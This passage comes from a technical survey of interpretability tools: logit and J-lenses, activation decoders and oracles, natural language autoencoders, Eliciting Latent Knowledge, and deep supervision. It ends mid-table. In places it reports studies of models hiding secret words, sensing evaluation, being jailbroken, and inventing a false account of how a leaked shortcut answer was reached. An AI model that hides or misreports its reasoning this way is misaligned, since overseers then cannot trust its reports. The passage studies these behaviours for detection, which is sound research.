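The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which Jₗ is the identity. Since Jₗ includes effects on later tokens, the J-lens can show words that the model is inclined to use at some point, even if they are unrelated to the next word. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the J-lens showed "orange" at a token in the middle of the word "crookedly".

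The J-lens recovered the most intermediate steps on all six sets of prompts where those steps were known, though it was only modestly ahead of the logit lens on two of them. The tuned lens recovered the fewest steps but was best at predicting the next word, where the J-lens was worst.

Gurnee and colleagues say that the tuned lens has given them no useful signal beyond the other two. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found it more useful, on a network where the logit lens showed the steps towards the word "worst" only in layers 9 to 11. The tuned lens made those steps readable about six layers earlier, and it decoded one unit in layer 5 as "opposite", an intermediate step rather than the answer. The results may differ because that paper read what individual units add to the running vector rather than the whole vector.

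### Limits of the newer lenses

The J-lens's readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It can only identify concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its output also doesn't show how concepts are related, so a list may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without indicating the connection between them.

Averaging over contexts can also make the J-lens less accurate for words with several meanings. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) studied the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B. At a country's own token, the J-lens ranked the country first or second among all words from layer 1 onwards. It ranked the ordinary words in their antonym and translation tests only about 200th at layer 4, and it did worse on words with more meanings. Their explanation is that a name has much the same effect wherever it appears, whereas the effect of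 a word like "flat" depends on which of its 24 dictionary senses applies in context. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them.

The J-lens has so far given modest results as a detector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used it just before a response to predict whether the model would produce a marker of evaluation awareness, meaning recognition that it is being tested. With Anthropic's way of reading the lens, the median AUROC across four benchmarks was 0.53, barely better than guessing. An extended word list raised the median to 0.72, but one benchmark stayed near chance.

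### Readable in two places, used in one

Like a probe, a lens can pick up information that the model doesn't use. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma prompts like "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's token, the state was typically among the J-lens's top five words from layer 7, and among the logit lens's top five from layer 22. The state became readable again at the last token of the prompt, shortly before the capital did.

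They then replaced the state's direction with that of another state, such as California for Texas. At the city's token, this edit made the model answer with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 trials. At the last token, it never did so in more than 8%, and on the Dallas prompt the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". The edit still affected the answer there, but the model apparently no longer used the state to look up a capital. A chart of lens readings would have shown "Texas" in both places and missed this difference.

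Zahedi and colleagues also found that when Gemma was told to reason step by step, its final answer was often the top word in some layer before it had written any reasoning. This happened for about 90% of the simple factual questions it got right and 39% to 63% of those that needed several steps. It happened for only 5% to 7% of puzzles about putting objects in order, where a plausible wrong answer was the top word more often. The researchers didn't edit these early answers, so it isn't known whether the model relied on them or worked the answer out again as it wrote.

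### Models that reason in hidden states

Some newer models do part of their reasoning without writing words. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes how Coconut and CODI feed a hidden vector back in as the next input instead of writing a token. People can't read these steps directly, so a lens would be especially useful.

The logit lens can sometimes read hidden reasoning steps in small models. In late 2025, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a CODI model that solves three-step arithmetic problems with six hidden vectors, and found the two intermediate results in the third and fifth vectors (*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*). Other hidden steps don't correspond to single words. In an example from *Lapras* (2026), a model for time-series questions, the logit lens spread each of six hidden steps over about 22 candidate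 tokens, while nearly every step of written reasoning had one clearly dominant token. The hidden steps may also matter less than they seem to, since *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that Coconut and CODI can often give the same answers to logic problems without them.

Other models run the same layers repeatedly before each word. Huginn, for example, repeats a block of four layers. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) read its vectors on arithmetic problems with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first applies the model's last two layers. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave words like "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits for the same vector. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words like "answer". Lu and colleagues found little sign that Huginn works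 out an intermediate result before the final one, but their tools may have failed to detect such a result.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, compared Huginn with Ouro, which runs its full stack of 48 layers four times. In Ouro, the logit lens matched the model's next word 64% to 71% of the time at the end of a loop, but only 1% to 7% in the middle of one. Ouro's vectors are readable at the end of each loop because training applies the output head there. Huginn was not trained this way, and its match rate was 15% to 25% throughout the repeated layers.

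The J-lens needed adjusting for these models. Wang and Reid gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. A J-lens fitted to the final output showed only punctuation during the first three loops. When they fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop, "Italy" appeared from the second loop onwards. In Huginn, a J-lens could read only about two repetitions ahead, so a blank reading further back would reflect the lens's limited range more than the model's computation.

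## Decoders that turn a hidden vector back into an image or text

A lens shows which single words a vector points to. A decoder is a larger head that turns the vector into a picture or whole sentences. Its output is easier to read than a lens's but harder to trust, because the decoder first has to learn what pictures or sentences look like, and some of what it produces may come from that learning rather than from the vector.

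### Redrawing the image from a classifier's layer

In *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, Schneider and Vlachos (2020) introduce ClaDec, a method that trains a decoder to reconstruct each input image from the activation vector of one layer in a frozen image classifier. The decoder can't restore details that the classifier has discarded by that layer, so details missing from the reconstructions should be ones the classifier doesn't use.

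Details can also be missing because the decoder reconstructs images poorly. To separate the two causes, Schneider and Vlachos train a reference autoencoder with the same design as ClaDec, except that its encoder learns to preserve the image instead of classifying it. If neither network reproduces the texture of a handbag, the design is probably the cause. If only ClaDec gets the shade of grey wrong, the classifier has discarded the shade.

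Suppose pictures of clothing differ a lot in brightness and only a little in the height of a handle, and the layer can store only one number. The autoencoder would store the brightness, because that reduces the pixel error most. A classifier trained to distinguish bags from shirts would store the handle height. ClaDec would then reconstruct handles better than the autoencoder, though its pictures would be less accurate overall.

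Schneider and Vlachos report results for 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They also trained new classifiers on only the redrawn pictures to see how much each set revealed about the class.

| Layer decoded | Pixel error, ClaDec | Pixel error, reference | New classifier's accuracy, ClaDec pictures | New classifier's accuracy, reference pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 28.6 | 8.5 | 89.0% | 83.0% |
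| Third from last | 4.6 | 3.6 | 87.7% | 86.3% |
| Fifth from last | 1.9 | 1.9 | 87.8% | 87.5% |

The early layer keeps nearly all the information the autoencoder keeps. The last layer has only ten numbers, one per class, and pictures decoded from it are poor copies of the input but easier to classify. The pictures can also show where a mistake arises. One misclassified sandal already looked like a sneaker when decoded from the third layer from the end, with the gaps between its straps filled in, while the reference autoencoder's reconstruction still looked like a sandal.

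The decoder's loss has an optional second term:

(1 − α) · (pixel error) + α · (classification loss on the redrawn picture).

Raising α makes the decoder favour pictures that the classifier labels correctly over accurate copies. With pixel error alone, the new classifier reached 88% accuracy. A moderate classification term raised this to 90%, while the pixel error rose only from 7.5 to 8.4. With the classification term alone, accuracy stayed at 90%, but the pixel error rose to about 285 and the pictures became unrecognisable. Schneider and Vlachos interpret the gain in accuracy as greater fidelity to the classifier. However, the classification term itself produces some of this gain, because it rewards the decoder for making each picture easy to assign to its true class.

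Handbags reconstructed from the last layer all had similar, standard shapes, which Schneider and Vlachos take as a sign that the classifier works with prototypes. The decoder alone could produce the same effect. Suppose the vector encodes only that the image shows a handbag, and one pixel has a brightness of 0.2 in half of the training handbags and 0.8 in the other half. The output with the lowest average squared error is 0.5, so the decoder draws an average handbag that the classifier doesn't store anywhere.

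### Recovering text, and the cost to privacy

Decoders can recover text inputs more completely. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) trained language models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activation vectors in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. When given the vectors of all tokens, the models produced text close to the original.

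To measure how much information the reconstructed texts preserved, Li and colleagues asked Llama factual questions about them, such as which currency a country uses. On all six kinds of question, its accuracy was within one percentage point of its accuracy with the original text. When the reconstruction came from a single token's vector, accuracy ranged from 5% to 49% with the better of two reconstruction models, compared with 43% to 82% for the original text.

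Sharing activation vectors can expose the text behind them, because anyone who can run the same model can generate as many pairs of texts and vectors as they need to train a decoder. A company that gives researchers the vectors of its users' messages should therefore assume that it has also given them the messages. Sharing only one vector per message reveals less of the text, but still reveals some of it. The questions in this test concerned short phrases about well-known things, so an unusual name or a long medical note may be harder to recover.

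### Asking a vector questions

A reconstructed text shows only the model's input, and people may be more interested in what the model is about to do with that input. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder to answer questions about this in ordinary sentences.

Each training example starts with an instruction and a message, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" A separate language model writes a fitting reply, along with questions and answers about the assistant's behaviour, for example "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". Pan and colleagues run the instruction and message through the model under study, called the target model, and save its vectors from layer 15. The decoder is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives the saved vectors at its first layer, where word vectors would normally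 go, followed by the question as text. Training minimises

−Σ ln p(aₜ | H, q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

where H is the set of saved vectors, q is the question, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the words of the answer. If the decoder gives "Like", "a" and "pirate" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, their product is 0.1 and the loss is 2.3. A decoder that was certain of all three words would have a loss of zero.

The decoder could take a shortcut by reading the word "pirate" from the instruction's vectors. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues leave those vectors out of some examples and give the decoder only the vectors for "What color is the sky?" These still contain some information about the instruction, because the target model uses earlier words when it processes later ones.

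Pan and colleagues trained the decoder on 16,732 examples and tested it on facts about people and things named in a text. It scored an average of 32 percentage points higher than linear probes and 38 higher than Patchscopes, an earlier method that inserts vectors into a model without training it. In another test, the target model had a hidden instruction to play a famous scientist, and the decoder received only the vectors of the user's messages. It identified the scientist 19 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the full conversation. The researchers warn that the decoder may learn to make things up, because nobody knows for certain what the training vectors contain.

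### Answers that come from the decoder

Li and colleagues repeated the factual test with a control in which Llama received the original text and the question, but no vectors. Llama got 64% right, the same as the LatentQA decoder working from vectors. With another model, Ministral, the scores were 68% from text and 61% from vectors. A decoder that reads "LeBron James" in a vector can answer "basketball" from its own knowledge, so a correct answer doesn't show that the target model had retrieved the sport.

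Li and colleagues tested which model's knowledge the decoder uses by making up people, with details such as home countries and favourite foods, and controlling which model learned about them.

| Which model learned the invented facts | What a faithful decoder should do | Accuracy of the LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Target model only | Report them | 0% on all six questions |
| Both | Report them | 15% to 33%, average 24% |
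| Decoder only | Never report them | 12% to 45%, average 27% |

The decoder did no better when the target model knew the facts than when it didn't. In the last two tests, each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses account for some of the score. But when only the decoder had learned the invented answers, even a lucky guess had to come from the decoder. Realistic names can hide the problem. When people's names suggested where they came from, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time, but this fell to 3% after Li and colleagues shuffled the countries.

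### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) suspected that such decoders had been trained on too little data. In *Activation Oracles*, they train decoders, which they call activation oracles, on about a million examples. These include questions from LatentQA as well as yes/no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive. A third kind of example needs no labels, because the oracle receives some vectors from a text and has to produce the words just before or after them.

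An oracle adds each vector v to its own activation h at a placeholder word, after rescaling v to the same length as h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

If h = (3, 4), its length is 5. A vector v = (0, 10) is scaled down to that length, giving (0, 5), and adding this to h gives (3, 9). With this rescaling, one oracle can read vectors from different layers, and the difference between two models' vectors, without further adjustment.

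Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on secrets that appear nowhere in the text. In the "Taboo" test, a model has learned to give hints about a word such as "moon" without ever saying it. The oracle, which had never trained on vectors from such models, named the word 21% of the time. The best earlier method for reading activations scored 4%. On hidden instructions written in code, the scores were closer, at 59% and 52%. For each test, the researchers wrote two versions of the question and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts. Prompting the model to continue a sentence like "The secret is", without looking inside it, worked better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

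A decoder could also score well by naming common words often. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a related kind of decoder for this problem by counting how often it names the secret words of other models. The decoder rarely names them, except for "book" and "song".

The oracles also made some progress on the invented-people problem. Given only a name, and with shuffled facts, oracles for the open-weight models answered about 14% of open questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Oracles can therefore retrieve some knowledge that only the target model has. The open-weight models answered more than 80% of such questions when asked directly, so their oracles missed most of this knowledge.

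They also give confident answers that are only guesses. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained similar oracles and found that rewording a question changed scores by up to 10 points. A question such as "Is the user Russian?" also suggests a plausible answer that the decoder can build on. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) avoids this by never giving its decoder the question.

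Most oracles read vectors from copies or variants of the model they started from. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a Ministral decoder trained to read Llama's vectors scored no more than 20% on any of the factual questions. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) had more success with small adapters that translate one model's vectors into a form another model can read.

### Forcing the answer through a short list of concepts

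When an activation oracle gives a surprising answer, nothing in its output shows which part of the vector led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by borrowing the idea of a concept bottleneck. An encoder scores each vector a against 32,768 learned directions, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b).

W₁ holds the directions, b is a constant, and W₂ turns the scores that are kept back into a vector. If there are four directions and only the two highest scores are kept, (0.2, 3.1, 0.9, 2.4) becomes (0, 3.1, 0, 2.4). The decoder receives only a′ and the question. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor the list to a particular answer.

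Huang and colleagues train the encoder and decoder together on web text. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads 32 words or word pieces, and the decoder predicts the next 16 from the compressed vectors of the last 16. They then freeze the encoder and teach the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user. An automated system labels each direction based on the texts that activate it most. These labels are assigned after training, unlike the concepts in an ordinary bottleneck, and some are odd. For one user the model assumed was male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

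One test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. Huang and colleagues asked each decoder what the assistant was thinking about and counted how often it mentioned the harmful action. Each method's score is its best from three wordings of the question. For a jailbreak disguised as a dream, the concept decoder scored 50%, while LatentQA and direct questions to the model both scored below 30%. For another jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's score, so the 16 concepts had left out important information.

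In a second test, the model received a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about a large prime number. When asked afterwards how it got the answer, it usually made up a clever method. The decoders often revealed the shortcut, but the version without a bottleneck again did best, and LatentQA did almost as well.

The list is more useful for checking a particular answer. When Llama refused harmful requests, the reason it gave was usually the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder's output expressed concern about legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. This is weak support, because the description also covers full stops and references to the future, and such a concept might be just as active on harmless requests. The support is stronger in a second example, in which Llama often gives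 the answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and the decoder's output sometimes mentioned dates. Date concepts were active in over 90% of these cases, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers had corrected the error by suppressing units related to dates.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a blog post about the same project, argues that a sparse list is valuable because people can inspect it, whether or not it matches the network's true building blocks. On this view, the list could later take a richer form, such as logical statements.

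### Descriptions that have to reproduce the vector

Natural language autoencoders apply the ClaDec idea in reverse, with the readable part in the middle. One language model, the verbaliser, describes a vector h in a few short paragraphs z. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to reproduce the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to reduce

‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of each vector, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The resulting descriptions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the vectors of several Claude models.

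Researchers can use a decoder that describes hidden vectors in text without thinking of a question first, which helps when a model does something unexpected. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The decoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

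Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a description by editing it. In one experiment, they told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind. Because the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it must have affected something the model used to choose its answer.

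However, many statements in the descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of claims about specific details were. Claims that recur across neighbouring words are more reliable.

The post traces part of the problem to how training begins. Claude first reads hundreds of thousands of texts and guesses what a model would be thinking about at the end of each, so that the verbaliser starts with readable English. An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B used deliberately false guesses from Claude instead. The resulting autoencoder made claims that were 99.3% implausible, yet it captured 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for a normal one. Even in the normal one, plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Both versions usually quoted the last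 word of the text correctly, which may have given the reconstructor much of the information it needed.

A false description can thus still identify a vector if it is consistently associated with that vector. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which the right vector could be identified from its description among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same vectors.

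Two recent projects try to make the descriptions more truthful. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trains the target model to make its activations easier to decode. In a small model, the share of context words that the verbaliser stated correctly rose from 6% to 44%, but a probe that recovered as many words was right about 80% of the time. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that rewarding true claims during the last stage of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but applying the reward throughout training made them vague. During longer ordinary training, scores on two of their tests peaked early and then fell, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

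Descriptions are less helpful for working out why a model did something. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested predictions of whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of three tools for reading activations improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. The autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it explicitly stated a causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

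### What the network knows, or what a person would say

Even a decoder that adds no information of its own can output what a person would believe instead of what the network has worked out, because the vector may contain both. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what its cameras will show. An output head called the reporter is trained to answer "Is the diamond still there?", using labels from people who watch the footage.

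Training could produce a reporter that translates what the network knows, or one that simulates what a person would say.

| Situation | Truth | Human label | Translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | No | Yes | No | Yes |

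In the first two situations, both reporters match every label, so their losses are equal no matter how much of this data is used. Adding the photograph makes things worse, because the people watching are fooled and their wrong label favors the simulator. The result then depends on which reporter is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues worry that it will be the simulator, because a more capable network may use concepts that are harder to translate, while the people watching reason much as before.

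A language model trained on human writing has probably already computed what people tend to say, so a linear probe could extract this even though it is too small to simulate a person itself. The probe experiments described earlier show a milder form of the problem. Most of the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested tracked obedience instead of honesty, and the truth probes of Ying and colleagues nearly failed when a model had deferred to the user. In both studies, adding examples where the two properties differ largely fixed the problem. This is encouraging, but the fix requires someone who knows the right answers, and nobody does in the photograph case.

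The 2021 report considers several remedies and describes how each could fail. Penalising complicated reporters won't help if simulating a person is simpler than translating the network. Checking that answers to related questions agree won't help if the simulated person also answers consistently. Giving people AI assistants improves the labels, but some tampering might still fool people even with this help. The report rejects a method if there is one plausible way it could fail, so these remedies might still work in practice.

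Newer decoders partly avoid human labels. Huang and colleagues first train their decoder to predict text, then train it on answers filtered for consistency with the target model's behaviour. This removes the direct reward for agreeing with a human judge. But if the target model tends to output what people want to hear, a decoder that predicts its behaviour well may do the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward only the reconstruction of the vector, and the experiment with false guesses shows that this favours the truth only weakly.

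There is some evidence that decoders can reveal more than a model's own answers do. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was and what an essay writer's native language was. For almost all of the 32 question wordings, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The researchers had the correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether decoders help with questions that people can't answer.

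Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no true answer to compare with when they asked whether Opus 4.6 believes that it is being tested, so they changed things that should affect the belief. When they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the descriptions mentioned a test less often or about as often as before in every case. A human simulator could pass this check, because a person would also find the new prompts less suspicious. The researchers then kept the prompts the same and added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations. Mentions of a test rose on all six evaluations, and they fell when the direction was subtracted. The descriptions therefore respond to the activations as well as to the wording of the prompt, but this experiment can't distinguish a model that believes it is being tested from one in which the idea of a test is merely active.

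## Side outputs trained together with the network

Probes, lenses and decoders can usually read only the information that a finished network already holds in its layers. A side output is trained together with the network, so its loss can push a layer to hold the information that the side output reports.

Most researchers who developed side outputs wanted more accurate networks, and making the layers readable was at best a secondary aim. There is therefore much more evidence about how side outputs affect accuracy than about what a person can learn from them.

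### One formula for several designs

Li, Zia and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts*, write the training loss as a weighted sum with one term per head:

L = Σᵢ λᵢ · ℓᵢ(yᵢ, qᵢ(h[dᵢ])).

The i-th head, qᵢ, takes as input h[dᵢ], the activation vector of the layer at depth dᵢ. The loss ℓᵢ measures the head's error against the correct label yᵢ, and the weight λᵢ sets how much this error counts toward the total loss. If the main task has a loss of 1.0 and two side outputs with weights of 0.3 have losses of 2.0 and 1.5, the total is 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 2.05.

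Several designs are special cases of this formula, and differ only in their labels and depths.

| Design | What the heads predict | Where the heads sit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | The final label | Last hidden layer |
| Multi-task learning | Several different labels | All on the last hidden layer |
| Deeply-supervised net | The final label, at every head | Every hidden layer |
| Intermediate concepts | Simpler facts first, the final label last | Increasing depths |

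A multi-task network might name a bird's species and estimate its age from the same hidden layer. (Koh and colleagues included a multi-task network in their comparison with bottlenecks.)

### Extra outputs as a training aid

Learning to predict an extra output can help a network with its main task, even if nobody needs that output. Caruana and de Sa showed in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors* (1996) that some features help more as extra outputs than as extra inputs. They trained a small network to compute σ(A + B) for two numbers between −5 and 5, each written as ten binary digits. Each of the 50 training examples also came with the value of σ(A − B).

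This value was useless as an extra input. A difference of 1 could come from 3 and 2 or from −2 and −3, so it doesn't show whether the sum is 5 or −5. The average error was 0.0647 with it and 0.0648 without it. When the network instead had to predict the difference as a second output, its error on the sum fell to 0.0631. To compute either the sum or the difference, the hidden layer has to turn the binary digits back into A and B, so training on one task also helps with the other.

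In further experiments, the extra features were noisy copies of A and B. They helped most as inputs when they had little noise. With more noise, using them as inputs made the network worse because it came to depend on them, but using them as outputs did not.

A network doesn't need its extra outputs after training, so they can be trained to predict information that won't be available later. Caruana and de Sa mention an earlier project on pneumonia risk, which had lab results for past patients but would not have them for future ones. Predicting the lab results as extra outputs worked better than estimating them and using the estimates as inputs. Concept labels are often missing for new cases too. For example, an expert might mark bone spurs on a few thousand old x-rays, but not on every new one.

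### Predicting the final answer early

Around 2014, the main obstacle to building deeper networks was the vanishing gradient. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives layer by layer. If every layer shrinks the gradient to a tenth, ten layers shrink it to a ten-billionth, and the early layers barely learn. A head attached to an early layer gives the gradient a much shorter path to that layer.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, attached a classifier to every hidden layer and trained them all to predict the final label. If C is the loss of one of these classifiers, including a penalty on large weights, it adds

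α · max(0, C − γ)

to the total, where α is its weight and γ is a threshold. With γ = 0.5, a classifier with a loss of 0.8 adds 0.3α, and one with a loss of 0.4 adds nothing. The classifiers thus stop influencing the network once they are good enough. Lee and colleagues reported the best results so far on four standard image datasets. Networks with and without the extra classifiers both reached almost zero error on the training images, but those with them did better on new images.

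They also said that their method makes the learning of hidden layers "direct and transparent". The published version, *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (2015), claims only that the method improves transparency. The accuracy of each classifier indicates how well its layer separates the classes, and researchers can watch it change during training. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (2022), likewise credit the method with some transparency because people can monitor the extra losses. This transparency is limited, since it might reveal that layer 3 separates herons from curlews, but not which features it uses.

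Linear probes give the same kind of information without changing the network, and they can reveal more. Alain and Bengio were surprised that their probes' predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. In a deeply-supervised net, that improvement would be expected because every layer is trained to help predict the label.

GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet competition for classifying photographs, was trained with small classifiers attached to two middle layers as side outputs. According to *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the network's designers added them because they were concerned about getting gradients through 22 layers. They weighted each classifier's loss by 0.3 and removed both classifiers after training. Li and Chen (2020), in *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives*, put the accuracy gain from these classifiers at only about 0.5%.

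The gain from side outputs may not have come from better gradients. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) reports that training looked virtually identical with and without side outputs until late in training, when the network with them moved slightly ahead. Removing the earlier of its two side outputs did no harm. If side outputs had worked by carrying gradients to the early layers, the benefit should have appeared early in training and depended on the earlier side output. The paper concludes that side outputs act as a regulariser, meaning they keep the network from fitting accidental details of its training data.

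Wang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*, used gradients to decide where to add a side output. They ran 10 to 50 training steps without one, found the layer where the average gradient fell below 10⁻⁷, and attached a classifier there. In a network with eight convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns), this was the fourth. The trained network misclassified 33.8% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 34.7% for an identical network trained the older way, by training a shallower network first and then adding layers. They removed the side output after training, so users of the finished network would not have seen it.

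### When early heads do harm

Later networks were much deeper, and simple side outputs often made them less accurate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, added a single intermediate classifier to a ResNet and gave its loss the same weight as the final classifier's. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this reduced the final classifier's accuracy by up to 7%. The accuracy fell more when the intermediate classifier was closer to the input.

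They suggest that the side output makes the early layers keep whatever helps with an immediate guess and lose details that later layers need. In a bird classifier, for example, an early layer might keep the overall colour of the plumage but lose the fine edges that later layers would have used to work out the shape of the beak. The early classifier is also not very accurate, because early layers mostly hold fine detail, while naming an object requires coarser features that summarise larger parts of the image.

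A comparison with DenseNets supports this explanation. In a DenseNet, every layer connects directly to all later layers, so later layers can recover details that the layer with the side output has lost. Huang and colleagues found that side outputs reduced a DenseNet's final accuracy much less. *Channel selection using Gumbel Softmax* (2018) also reports that intermediate classifiers tend to degrade a ResNet but not a DenseNet.

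Li and Chen propose as a further cause that heads at different depths may push the weights of their shared layers in different directions. If one head's loss has a derivative of 0.4 with respect to a shared weight and another's has a derivative of −0.3, the two derivatives mostly cancel and the weight hardly changes.

The design of the heads also affects accuracy. In *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2019) trained an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet with two side outputs. Simple classifiers lowered the network's accuracy by 1.17 percentage points, while more elaborate ones, made from the same building blocks as the network, raised it by 0.60 points. When Sun and colleagues also trained the heads to match each other's predictions, the gain grew to 2.38 points. The full method increased training time from about 20 hours to 37, mostly because of the elaborate heads.

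Side outputs can also make wrong labels more harmful. On another dataset, Sun and colleagues replaced half of the training labels with wrong ones. This reduced an ordinary DenseNet's accuracy from 94.6% to 82.1%, and with side outputs but no matching, accuracy was 80.5%. The noise in Caruana and de Sa's experiments was less harmful because it affected only the extra outputs, whereas in Sun and colleagues' experiment the main task had wrong labels too.

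Elaborate heads are therefore better for accuracy but worse for showing what a layer contains. A head with several blocks of its own can compute much of the answer itself, as the structure modules in the AlphaFold experiment may have done. If a simple head does well, the layer must already hold the answer in a simple form, but training the layer to hold it that way may make the final prediction worse.

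### Stopping early

Some networks keep their side outputs after training and use them to save computation. In an early-exit network, each head gives a prediction and a measure of confidence, such as the probability of the most likely class. If the confidence is above a threshold, the network stops there. In an example from Huang and colleagues, even a small network can recognise a horse photographed in a typical pose, but recognising one from an unusual angle takes a larger network.

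Suppose a network has exits after 1, 2 and 4 units of computation, and 50%, 30% and 20% of photographs leave at these exits, respectively. The average computation per photograph is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9 units, less than half the 4 units needed to run the whole network.

Huang and colleagues designed a new network with DenseNet-style connections to avoid the loss of accuracy they had found in the ResNet. It also computes fine and coarse features at every depth, so even the earliest classifier can use coarse features. In *Channel selection using Gumbel Softmax*, small trained gates control when a DenseNet stops. The early classifiers were more accurate on the images the gates selected than on all images, so the gates did pick out the easier ones.

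When a network exits early, the side output becomes the final prediction, so the user reads the same output that the system acts on. The user also learns that an early layer was enough for a confident prediction, but not which features produced that confidence. Those features may be a bad basis for the prediction. For example, a classifier that relies on backgrounds could exit early with the wrong answer on a waterbird standing in a forest.

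### Facts on the way to the answer

Side outputs can predict simpler facts than the final label. Peralta, Reyes and colleagues (2019), in *A Proposal of Neural Networks with Intermediate Outputs*, suggest attaching outputs to the hidden layers of an image classifier to predict attributes such as a hat or a beard. If every side output predicts the final label, a person learns at which layer the network reaches its answer but little about how it does so.

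Li, Zia and colleagues built a larger system of this kind that finds the keypoints of a car in a photograph, such as the corners of the windshield. Four heads at increasing depths in the network predict, in turn, the direction the car faces, which keypoints are hidden, where the keypoints are in three dimensions, and where they are in the photograph. The order follows the geometry, since the direction of the car largely determines which keypoints are visible.

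Few photographs come with all these labels, so the researchers used rendering software, which provided exact values, to generate 600,000 pictures from 472 computer models of cars. They trained the network only on these pictures and tested it on real photographs.

They explain why intermediate labels might help with a network that has one hidden unit:

y = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + b₂).

The true weights (w₁, w₂, b₁, b₂) are (3, 1, −2, −7). The training examples are x = 1, 2 and 3, and the correct output for each is 0. Training could also produce the weights (1, 3, −1, −10).

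| x | Hidden value, true weights | Output, true weights | Hidden value, wrong weights | Output, wrong weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
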